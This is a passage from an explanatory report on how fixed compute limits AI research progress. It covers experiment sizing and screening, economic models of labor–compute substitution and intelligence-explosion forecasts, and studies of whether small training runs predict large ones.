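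The best size also depends on why small runs mislead. If the only problem is random error, which averages out as runs get larger, a 1% rise in c raises r by (1 − r²)/2 percent. For any plan with 50 to 1,000 runs, the company should then enlarge its runs until r is between about 0.8 and 0.9, based on exact values of a(n). But if small models respond to an idea differently from large ones, a larger run reduces the resulting error only if it behaves more like the target.

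### When the list of ideas is long enough

Suppose each researcher proposes one idea, all the ideas look equally promising beforehand, and the company can choose among the three run sizes in the table. With ten researchers, its expected gain is 1.39s. With 100 researchers, it switches to medium runs and its expected gain rises to 1.51s, an increase of 9% for ten times as many researchers.

With 1,000 researchers, the company does best to test 100 ideas chosen at random and ignore the rest. The gain stays at 1.51s, so the last 900 researchers add nothing. If the company instead tests everyone's idea, it has to shrink the runs, and the gain falls to 0.97s, about a third lower than with 100 researchers and also lower than with ten. If the company can choose any run size, the gain stops rising even sooner, at about 45 ideas.

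A larger budget does not necessarily require more ideas. With a budget of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the company could run 1,000 medium tests and gain 1.94s, or run 100 large ones and gain 2.26s. It should spend the extra budget on larger runs, so it still needs only 100 ideas.

The closest published counterpart is *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024), by statisticians at Stanford and Netflix. It studies A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. The users are the scarce resource, as chips are in AI research. In one variant of the problem, the company can adopt only one of the ideas it tests. In simulations, the expected gain rises and then falls as the company divides its users among more ideas. A company that runs too few tests misses very good ideas, while one that runs too many gets results so noisy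 that the apparent winner is often just lucky.

### What would still help

A company with more ideas than it can test well can still benefit from better ones. If the average idea improves by 0.1s, the expected gain also rises by 0.1s. To get the same improvement from extra medium runs, the company would need about 60% more budget.

Raising the spread of ideas, s, by 10% raises the gain by at least 10%, and by slightly more if the tests stay equally noisy, because larger differences are easier to detect. With 100 medium runs, increasing the spread by 0.1s helps as much as raising the average by 0.15s. This favors researchers with unusual ideas, even if those ideas are somewhat worse on average.

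The company can also look for tests that predict better without using more compute. If medium runs had r = 0.7 instead of 0.6, the gain would rise from 1.51s to 1.76s. Getting the same gain from more runs at r = 0.6 would take about 350 runs, or three and a half times the budget. So a researcher who designs a better proxy run may contribute more than hundreds who propose ideas.

The reverse can also happen. A set of 1,000 runs with r = 0.4 gives a gain of 1.30s, which is less than the gain from 100 runs with r = 0.6. Drug research shows that better tools don't guarantee cheaper discoveries. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge scientific and technological advances.

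Extra ideas become useful again if someone can rank them without using chips. Suppose experienced researchers rate 1,000 proposals, and their ratings have a correlation of only 0.2 with the true gains. The 100 top-rated proposals are then about 0.35s better on average than the whole list. Testing them with medium runs gives a total gain of about 1.8s, compared with 1.51s for 100 proposals picked at random. The extra 900 researchers now add to the gain, but only because experienced researchers rated the proposals first.

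### A cheap screen first

The company can do some of this ranking with small runs. For example, it could spend half its budget of 1,000 on small runs of 500 ideas and the other half on medium runs of the best 50.

The best tenth of the small-run results average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.3, the 50 ideas that pass the screen are therefore about 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.53s better than the average idea. Using medium runs to pick the best of the 50 adds about 1.27s. The total gain is about 1.8s, which is 19% more than 100 medium runs give without a screen.

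This calculation assumes that the errors in the small and medium runs are independent. If a small run is just a noisier version of a medium one, the gain is about 1.7s. Even an inaccurate screen is worth running as long as its r is above roughly 0.1, because it uses only a tenth as much compute per idea as a medium run. If its r were zero, the company would waste half its budget and gain only 1.35s.

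A third round raises the gain to about 2.1s with the same total compute of 1,000. The rounds are small runs of 300 ideas, medium runs of the best 40 and large runs of the best three. This works like successive halving, except that each round moves closer to the target scale.

Screening also raises the number of ideas the company can use. In the two-round version, the best number of ideas to screen is between 500 and 600, compared with a best number of 100 without screening. Beyond that, the company again has to choose between ignoring ideas and taking compute away from the medium runs used to make the final choice. The optimum is flat, so screening 300 ideas gives almost as much as screening 500.

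### Paying for better attempts

Wang and colleagues use similar mathematics for a different choice. They study tasks for AI agents, such as speeding up a piece of code, in which an automatic scorer can grade every attempt and only the best attempt matters. An attempt can come from one agent or from a team of agents. If the scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each attempt uses c agents out of a budget of B, the expected best score is about

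μ + σ√(2 ln(B/c))

The square root is again the approximation to a(B/c), but this formula has no r because the scorer measures each attempt's true quality. σ is the spread between attempts at the same task, whereas s is the spread between ideas. In the one-stage model, a larger c makes the test of the same idea more accurate, while here it adds more agents, which may produce a better attempt. The budget is the number of agents, each working for a fixed time, so it is closer to inference compute than to experiment compute.

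An expensive method with mean μ₂ and spread σ₂ beats a method that needs one agent per attempt, with mean μ₁ and spread σ₁, if

μ₂ + σ₂√(2 ln(B/c)) > μ₁ + σ₁√(2 ln B)

Wang and colleagues calculate what this requires when the spreads are equal and one method uses ten times as much compute as the other. With exact values of a(n), the compute-intensive method's mean must be higher by 1.30σ for a budget of 20 agents, 0.97σ for 100 and 0.73σ for 1,000. The required advantage shrinks as the budget grows because the company can already run many attempts, so the ones it gives up would have added little. In their experiments, the compute-intensive method was a team of ten agents.

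This suggests that it can be worth thinking longer about each research proposal. Thinking ten times as long about each idea leaves a tenth as many ideas, but when ideas are plentiful, this matters little if the average idea gets noticeably better.

### Adopting every good idea

The one-stage model assumes that the company adopts a single winner, but a company that can combine improvements collects the sum of their gains. This can reverse the ranking of the three plans, and much then depends on whether the average idea is harmless or harmful:

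| What the company adopts | 1,000 small runs | 100 medium runs | 10 large runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best idea; the average idea has no effect | 0.97s | 1.51s | 1.39s |
| Every promising idea; the average idea has no effect | 120s | 24s | 3.6s |
| Every promising idea; the average idea does harm of size s | 0.03s | 1.2s | 0.6s |

An idea is promising if its expected gain, given its result and the average of all ideas, is above zero. If the average idea has no effect, any above-average result is enough. Under this assumption, the company adopts about 500 ideas after 1,000 small runs. About 200 of them are actually harmful, but the gains from the good ones outweigh the harm. Testing more ideas therefore always helps in this case, however small the tests become.

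If the average idea does harm of size s, a small-run result has to be 3.3 standard deviations above average before the idea is worth adopting. Only about one idea in 2,300 does that well, so when the company runs 1,000 small tests, it usually adopts nothing. A medium-run result has to be 1.7 standard deviations above average, and about five ideas in 100 pass.

The harmful case seems closer to AI research. Changes to a carefully tuned model will often make it worse, and every change complicates the code. The gains in the second row also depend on 500 changes working independently, which is hard to believe.

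Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derive an exact formula for the value of a test when gains follow a normal distribution. If the average idea isn't neutral, the first few test subjects are worth almost nothing, because no plausible result would change the decision. The value then rises faster and faster until the test reaches a certain size, and more and more slowly after that. In one of their examples, a chain of 1,000 shops considers a change expected to lower revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. By their formula, trying it in 10 shops raises expected revenue by about 0.013%, and trying it in 40 raises it by about 0.14%, roughly ten times as much.

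Sudijono and colleagues use this shape to find how many ideas a company should test. One test size gives the most value per user, and the best plan is to run as many tests of that size as the budget allows. If the company has fewer ideas than that, it should test them all equally, with larger tests. Ideas beyond that number add nothing, so the number of useful ideas is limited in this case too, although the limit may be very high. They estimate that the best number of tests at Netflix would be several orders of magnitude above current practice if tests had no costs of their own. They caution that ideas may get worse as a company looks for many more of them.

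Extra chips also help a company more if it can combine improvements. Doubling the budget then doubles the number of tests and the total gain, as long as the company still has untested ideas of the same quality. If it can adopt only one idea, going from 100 medium runs to 200 raises the gain by 9%.

### Rare, very large gains

With normally distributed gains, the best of 1,000 ideas is only 29% further above average than the best of 100. The gap is larger if the distribution has fat tails, meaning that a few ideas are enormously better than the rest. For large gains, the share of ideas whose gain exceeds x then falls in proportion to 1/x^α, where a smaller α means more extreme successes. The best of n gains grows roughly as n^(1/α), so if α is 2, the best of 1,000 ideas is about three times as good as the best of 100.

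*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) models a company that divides its users among many ideas and adopts every idea that looks worthwhile. The company should test more ideas, if necessary with fewer users each, when the distribution of idea quality has very fat tails, and run a few large tests when the tails are thinner.

An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), puts the dividing line at α = 3 with a simple argument. A test with m users has a random error proportional to 1/√m. If the company adopts only ideas whose results far exceed this error, it will catch nearly all gains above some multiple of 1/√m and miss most smaller ones. The total of the gains above that level is proportional to m^((α−1)/2).

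If α is 2, doubling the number of users in a small test raises its value by 41%. Using the extra users to test a second idea instead raises the total value by 100%, so more tests are better. If α is 4, doubling the test raises its value by 183%, so fewer, larger tests are better. At α = 3, the two choices are equally good. This applies to small tests of ideas that do slight harm on average. Once a test is very large, extra users always add little, because they only help to settle cases where the idea's effect is close to zero.

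The draft estimates the tails from 1,466 tests on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, averaging about 20 million users each. For Bing's main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was about 1.15. At that α, a test with one million users is worth 75% as much as one with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the overall gain by about 18.5%. But for two measures of long-term use, α was about 4, so the same company could need small tests for one goal and large ones for another. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing estimates to other settings, including newer products.

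If the values of AI research ideas have tails as fat as those at Bing, many more researchers could be useful, because each additional idea has a small chance of being worth more than all the others together. But the result also requires small tests to detect the large successes. A small A/B test shows the same product to fewer people, so its only weakness is random error, whereas a small training run uses a different model. If a breakthrough works only in large models, even a thousandfold gain at the target scale may not show up in a small run. We can't infer from the correlation r measured on ordinary ideas whether rare, important ones show up in small runs.

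The best result can also be lower than a normal distribution predicts. Wang and colleagues checked their formula on 12 tasks and found that it overestimated the best of 100 single agents when scores were far from normal. In one task, placing advertisements on a grid, single agents scored 62 on average with a standard deviation of 17.9. The formula with the exact a(100) predicts a best score of about 107, on a scale that ends at 100, but the measured value was 77. Most of the spread came from failed attempts, which made σ large without making any attempt better. Some changes in AI research similarly break the training, and a company that includes these failures when it estimates s will expect too much from testing more ideas.

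### Ideas that resemble each other

The value of a long list also depends on the ideas being independent. Suppose that 100 researchers all follow the same approach, and that half the variance in their ideas' gains comes from whether that approach is any good. Testing can't select for the shared half, because that half raises or lowers every idea's gain together. The remaining differences are smaller, so they are harder to detect in the noise. The expected gain from 100 medium runs falls from 1.51s to about 0.83s. To make up for this with more ideas from the same approach, the company would need around 200,000 medium runs.

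If the 100 ideas come from ten different approaches instead, testing them can also reveal which approaches are better, and most of the loss disappears. This may matter especially for automated researchers, because copies of one AI model that read the same past results will probably propose similar things. A thousand copies may therefore supply far fewer than a thousand independent ideas. Giving them different starting points, or using different models, could add more than starting another thousand copies.

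## Economic models of when more researchers stop helping

Successive halving and the one-stage model track individual tests. Economists usually skip such details and treat research as a production process that turns labor and compute into better software. Their models are cruder, but they cover all of a company's research work, including tasks that need no compute, such as fixing bugs and rereading old results. The results of these models depend heavily on how well extra labor can substitute for compute when compute is fixed.

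### A formula with a ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a standard economic formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, to AI research. Let L be research labor and K compute, both in units that make today's level 1. Then

pace of software progress = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Today's pace is also 1, so at a pace of 10 a company makes as much progress in one month as it would in ten months at today's pace. The weight w sets how much compute matters relative to labor. Forethought uses 0.5, so 1% more of either input would now raise the pace by about 0.5%.

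The parameter ρ sets how easily labor can replace compute. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K at 1 the pace approaches a ceiling of w^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^0.5 × L^0.5, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. The pace then grows with the square root of labor and has no ceiling.

| Labor, with compute fixed | Pace at ρ = 0 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = −0.4 |
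|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10.4 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The value of one more researcher falls much faster than the pace rises. As a share of what one more researcher adds today, it comes to:

| Labor, with compute fixed | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 32% | 21% | 14% |
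| 100 times | 10% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 times | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.06% |

With 1,000 times the labor, a company needs about 240 extra researchers to gain what one adds today if ρ = −0.2, and about 1,700 if ρ = −0.4. Extra researchers can lose most of their value even when there is no ceiling on progress, since the company then still needs 32.

The ceiling also depends heavily on w. At ρ = −0.2, it is about 6 if w is 0.7 and about 410 if w is 0.3. A company's spending on each input would help estimate the right weight, but AI companies publish very little about how they split their research spending, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out.

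Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the spread of scores), instead of ρ. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), there is a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. Forethought cites an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. Even a company that reached its ceiling would probably slow down over time, because new ideas tend to become harder to find.

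### What four AI companies' spending suggests

Estimates of σ from factories may not apply to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates σ for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to staff, so a company that can easily replace staff with compute should have moved strongly towards compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 0.7 will use about 1.6 times as much compute per employee, while one with σ = 2.58 will use about six times as much. They get 2.58 when they measure compute in the ordinary way. By that estimate, labor and compute are strong substitutes and progress has no ceiling.

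They then try a different input, the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to the company's largest training runs. They calculate it as research compute divided by training compute, times a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. Training runs have grown so fast that one such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation costs less. Spending still shifted from wages to compute, as would happen if companies could not replace these experiments with staff. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although σ can't be negative in the model. At σ = 0, adding researchers doesn't help unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

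Research compute is the weakest figure in the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly numbers, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define training differently. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor for every company and year, the error would not distort the results, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, it could distort both.

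The assumption is especially problematic for the second estimate, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The estimate therefore depends entirely on how headcount varied with wages, chip prices and the size of training runs, and not on whether companies ran more or fewer of these experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong for this reason.

Their other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The contrast between the two estimates remains when they use only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, or leave out 2024. But when they calculate compute prices differently, the higher estimate drops to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 would imply a ceiling, though one above 300 with equal weights.

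Neither version is clearly right. The ordinary version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the ordinary version were correct.

### Arguments for a high ceiling

Forethought is mainly interested in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without new chips. It regards fixed compute as one of the strongest objections to this scenario, but expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0, above nearly all the estimates from other industries.

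One argument against relying on those estimates is that the ratio of labor to capital in the underlying data typically varies by a factor of only about two. If a company doubles its labor, the CES formula predicts a pace of 1.41 for ρ = 0, 1.40 for ρ = −0.2 and 1.38 for ρ = −0.4. Those predictions are nearly impossible to tell apart in messy data, but at 1,000 times the labor they differ by a factor of more than six. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, though it doesn't show which way they are wrong. The real curve could flatten sooner than the formula predicts.

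Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that companies can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent methods that suit the new mix. Forethought thinks that fast automated researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of years. But they would have to find out which new methods work, which may itself take experiments.

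Forethought also objects that the CES formula treats research progress as limited by its scarcest input. There may be several ways to improve AI, and only one has to work despite the shortage of compute. Researchers could design more informative experiments, collect better data, or improve the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. A skeptic could reply that approaches needing few experiments may also produce small gains or stop producing them early. Researchers would also still need a training run to confirm that new data is better.

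Forethought also argues against values of ρ below about −0.3, because they would mean that even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could not speed up progress tenfold. It finds such a low ceiling implausible because these researchers could optimize every part of the software and stop unpromising runs early. They could also shrink experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Forethought bases this judgment partly on conversations with AI researchers and concedes that a skeptic could accept the low ceiling.

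Many of these gains come from better or faster researchers, but Forethought points out that the economic estimates describe only the effect of more workers.

For ρ within its preferred range, Forethought expects limited compute to matter little at first. With ten times the labor, progress is 2.8 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast at ρ = 0. But with 100,000 times the labor, it is 20 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 316 times as fast at ρ = 0. Forethought tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as software gains within a year equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute.

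### The dispute over near-frontier experiments

The most direct objection to the ceiling is that K can grow even if the number of chips is fixed. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. The ceiling in the CES formula is proportional to K, so doubling the number of useful experiments raises the ceiling from 32 to 64.

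Whether more efficient algorithms let a company run more useful experiments depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. Suppose a company uses 10 million GPU-hours for its largest training run and 3 million for experiments, and that an experiment must be at least 1% of the size of the largest run to be informative. Each experiment then takes at least 100,000 GPU-hours, so the company can run at most 30. Now suppose its algorithms become twice as efficient. If it trains an equally good model with 5 million GPU-hours, the minimum falls to 50,000 GPU-hours and it can run 60 experiments. But if it uses all 10 million to train a better model, the minimum stays at 100,000 and it can still run only 30.

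Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that are ever smaller fractions of the largest training run's size, and that a shortage of near-frontier experiments doesn't seem to have stopped progress in the past. Over ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so those chips could run fewer experiments of near-frontier size. If the number of such experiments were the real constraint, algorithms should have improved more slowly.

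The historical argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on the world's total, which may be the wrong measure. A company that spends 100 times as much on its largest run can also spend 100 times as much on experiments, and so run as many near-frontier experiments as before. The number of researchers also grew over those years, which may have hidden the effect of scarcer experiments.

The argument from extrapolation is stronger, but it requires researchers to keep getting better at extrapolating. A company that can learn from runs a thousandth of the size can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. But if that factor stays at 1,000, it raises the ceiling once and leaves σ unchanged. A model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, may also be too weak to use tools or reason through a long problem, however many experiments a company runs on it.

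A company could also stop enlarging its models for a while and work on a smaller size that takes little compute to test. It would give up the benefits of scale, but that might be worthwhile if its researchers could improve the smaller models many times faster.

### Duplicated work

Even with plenty of chips, two researchers may have the same idea or fix the same bug without knowing it. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and represent it with an exponent λ between 0 and 1. If F is the research effort that the CES formula gives, the pace of progress is proportional to F^λ. With λ = 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double its pace.

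At ρ = −0.2, 1,000 times the labor raises the pace to 10.4 times its starting level if no work is duplicated, but only to 3.2 times if λ is 0.5. The ceiling falls from 32 to 5.7, the same as for ρ = −0.4 without duplication. So if extra researchers help very little, the reason could be scarce chips or duplicated work, and buying more chips may not address the cause.

Doubling both labor and compute would separate the effect of λ from that of ρ. If there is no duplication, the pace doubles whatever ρ is, but if λ is 0.5, it rises by only 41%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. Their answers could give a rough value for λ but would help much less in estimating ρ, because doubling labor alone has nearly the same effect at ρ = 0 as at ρ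 = −0.4.

### When coordination is the limit

A model with an exponent like λ still implies that a company could reach any pace of progress by adding enough researchers and chips together. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right because some steps have to wait for others. Ho and Whitfill's endless copies of Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes for much the same reason.

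Trammell therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes everything that helps people or agents divide up research, work side by side, and combine their results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Effective research input is the smaller of the research inputs a company has and the amount its parallelization technology can use. If its tools can keep only 2,000 agents usefully busy, the 2,001st adds nothing, and extra chips don't help either. The value of another researcher abruptly drops to zero at this limit, whereas in the CES formula it falls gradually.

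AI research has at least two such limits. Each step of a training run needs the result of the one before, so more chips allow more runs at once but can't make a single run instantaneous. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another, learn from each other's results and fit their work together.

What happens after AI automates research depends on how quickly these limits recede:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Effect of automating research |
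|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs grow | The same as in models without the limit |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technology they are improving | Progress still accelerates explosively, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

In the best case, the company can always put its new researchers to work. In the middle case, the number of researchers grows faster than the number it can use, but the latter still grows fast enough for progress to speed up further progress. In the worst case, the number of automated researchers may grow explosively while the number it can use grows at a steady rate.

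Trammell doesn't estimate which case applies to AI. He thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that research was limited more by a lack of inputs than by the difficulty of parallelizing it. Automated researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without training. He expects this to greatly increase the number that can work together, but a one-time increase wouldn't keep up with a population that keeps growing.

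The mathematics of shared testing partly supports this optimism, since 10,000 testers can search a list efficiently with about ten rounds of sharing. But those testers know the list in advance, and their results are easy to combine. Trammell suggests measuring the limit in real research by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and a fixed time to work on it. The results would show when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how far that point moves with better coordination tools.

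### Chips for thinking and chips for testing

In the CES formula, extra labor uses no compute. Automated researchers do, so adding them can reduce K as well as raise L. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and 10,000 GPUs for experiments, and replaces the people with equally good agents that each need a fifth of a GPU. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, its pace would change as follows:

| Agents | GPUs left for experiments | Pace |
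|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9,000 | 2.0 |
| 17,000 | 6,600 | 2.6 |
| 25,000 | 5,000 | 2.4 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

The best number of agents is about 17,000, and each agent beyond that slows the company down. If the whole cluster could run m times the original workforce, the best split gives experiments m^(1/6) times as many GPUs as agents. Here m is 50, so agents get 34% of the GPUs. If each agent needed one-twentieth as much compute, m would be 1,000 and the agents' best share would fall to 24%, although their number would rise to about 240,000. At ρ = 0, the best share is half for any value of m.

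*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, suggests a way to measure how much experiment compute, researcher inference and human labor each contribute. If a company spends its money as effectively as it can, an input's share of spending shows how strongly research effort responds to that input. If inference were 5% of research spending, doubling it would raise research effort by about 3.5%. These spending shares are not public. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the share itself.

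The paper also estimates how close AI is to speeding up its own progress without more chips or people. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. A generous estimate of the actual increase, based on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity, is 9%. That estimate applies to companies with their present mix of inputs. If they add ever more agents to the same experiment chips, the gain from each extra point should shrink, but the paper doesn't estimate how quickly.

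*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model. It distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work AI does per unit of inference compute, and both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. An explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations. The model's ceiling on research capacity comes from the tasks that only humans can do. If AI can do half the tasks, research capacity can't exceed about 6 times what the human staff could do alone, and if AI can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. A shortage of experiment chips could stop progress well before research capacity reaches these limits, so the 49% figure isn't evidence that an explosion could happen with fixed experiment compute.

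More hopeful results can also depend on growing compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. But in its model, higher economic output pays for more research, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can't count on that.

AI can also make more progress with the same K if it gets better at choosing experiments, a skill called research taste. *TasteVal* estimates how quickly this skill improves as models become more capable and uses the result in a simulation called the AI Futures Model. The share of simulations in which improving research taste is enough to keep progress accelerating rises from 51% to 88%. This figure depends on assumptions about parts of research taste that the benchmark doesn't measure.

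### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to estimate the effect of more and better labor without a formula. They compare AutomatedCorp with two weaker companies, each using 10 million H100-years of compute in total:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
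| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | None above today's median | Similar to today's | All world-class |

The differences in working time stand for differences in speed. Readers are supposed to ignore practical problems, such as SlowCorp having to fit every training run into a week.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. They argue that if losing so much labor slows a company down at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. Their best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20-fold speedup. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why adding labor to today's level would matter so much less than removing it.

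The CES formula provides such an explanation. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that crowding gets worse as a company grows, with an exponent of 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for the step to 200,000. Together with the differences in speed, this gives SlowCorp about 160 times less effective labor than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 160 times more. Leaving quality aside, the formula predicts:

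| | SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 13 times slower | 13 times faster |
| ρ = −0.2 | 23 times slower | 7 times faster |
| ρ = −0.4 | 39 times slower | 4 times faster |

Somebody who believes in a low ceiling can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be crippled and still expect little from AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this view to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of the water produces far less, but 100 times the water hardly helps, because land then limits the harvest. Companies that spend sensibly on both labor and compute might be in the same situation, with neither input in excess.

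They doubt that the balance is so delicate. The compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and it would be a coincidence if labor stopped being useful at exactly today's level. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have weaker researchers. The aliens could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that faster thinking wouldn't help them. But if near-frontier experiments are the constraint, the growth in compute is weaker evidence, because the size of training runs grew along with it.

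SlowCorp is also hard to imagine fairly, because it would have more than 600,000 H100s per employee, and nobody today knows how to do research with so many chips and so few people. A field that had always worked under those conditions would have built tools to search for improvements automatically, and might be much less than ten times slower. If so, the comparison exaggerates both how much progress slows with less labor and how much it speeds up with more.

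## Experiments on whether small runs predict large ones

A shortage of near-frontier experiments matters less if researchers can learn what they need from smaller ones. To test this, researchers try the same datasets or model designs at a small and a large size and compare the rankings. The large models in these studies usually have only about a billion parameters. Small runs are useful for choosing training data and some aspects of model design, if researchers tune and score them well. They are worse at predicting the size of a gain, and short reinforcement learning runs can be badly misleading.

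### Choosing training data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 data recipes, which are different ways of selecting, filtering and mixing training text. For each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. They repeated runs with three random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its data. The project took about 820,000 H100-hours.

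The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. For each pair, the team checked whether the recipe that won at a small size also won at 1 billion parameters, judged by accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The winner at 150 million parameters also won at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores follow normal distributions, this corresponds to a predictive correlation, r, of about 0.81.

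The smaller model needs about 2% as much compute, so a company could test all 25 recipes for about half the compute of one large run. Under the one-stage model, the winner of those small tests would be about 1.6s better than the average recipe. Testing all 25 at the large size would raise this to 2.0s at most and take about 50 times the compute.

*Olmix* (2026) studies how much of each kind of text to train on, and finds that models with more than 15 million parameters rank the mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models do. With 1 million parameters the rank correlation falls to 0.73, which the paper describes as too unreliable. Outside language models, *Predictable Scaling* (2026) reports that small proxy runs cut the compute for exploring changes to a commercial recommendation system by 79% to 88%. In the larger of its two models, though, the proxies' errors in predicting clicks were about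 twice the noise floor.

### Less noisy measures

The 80% in *DataDecide* is an average, and results differed widely between benchmarks. Tiny models could rank the recipes on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that ranked the recipes better than chance were partly trained versions of the target models.

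Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain much of this difference with two quantities. A benchmark's signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training, again relative to the average. Neither quantity alone predicts how often the winner among small models also wins among large ones, but the ratio of signal to noise explains about 63% of the variation between benchmarks.

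Researchers can improve the ratio by changing how they score an answer. Accuracy counts only whether the model gets the answer right, so a small model that fails nearly every mathematics problem reveals little about its training data. Bits per byte instead measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. It can improve long before the model gets anything right. Heineman and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two recipes would win at 1 billion:

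| Benchmark | Right choices using accuracy | Right choices using bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 74% | 95% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68% | 95% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51% | 90% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 60% | 62% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73% | 73% |
| Average over 30 benchmarks | 77% | 84% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well small runs predict large ones, because the large models were also scored on the new measure. Predicting which large model will assign more probability to a correct proof is easier than predicting which will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues attempted the harder task, using the probability small models gave the correct answer to predict large models' accuracy. The share of right choices rose from near chance to about 80% for programming, but stayed near chance for mathematics. So a smoother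 measure can reveal some, but not all, abilities before they appear in the ordinary score.

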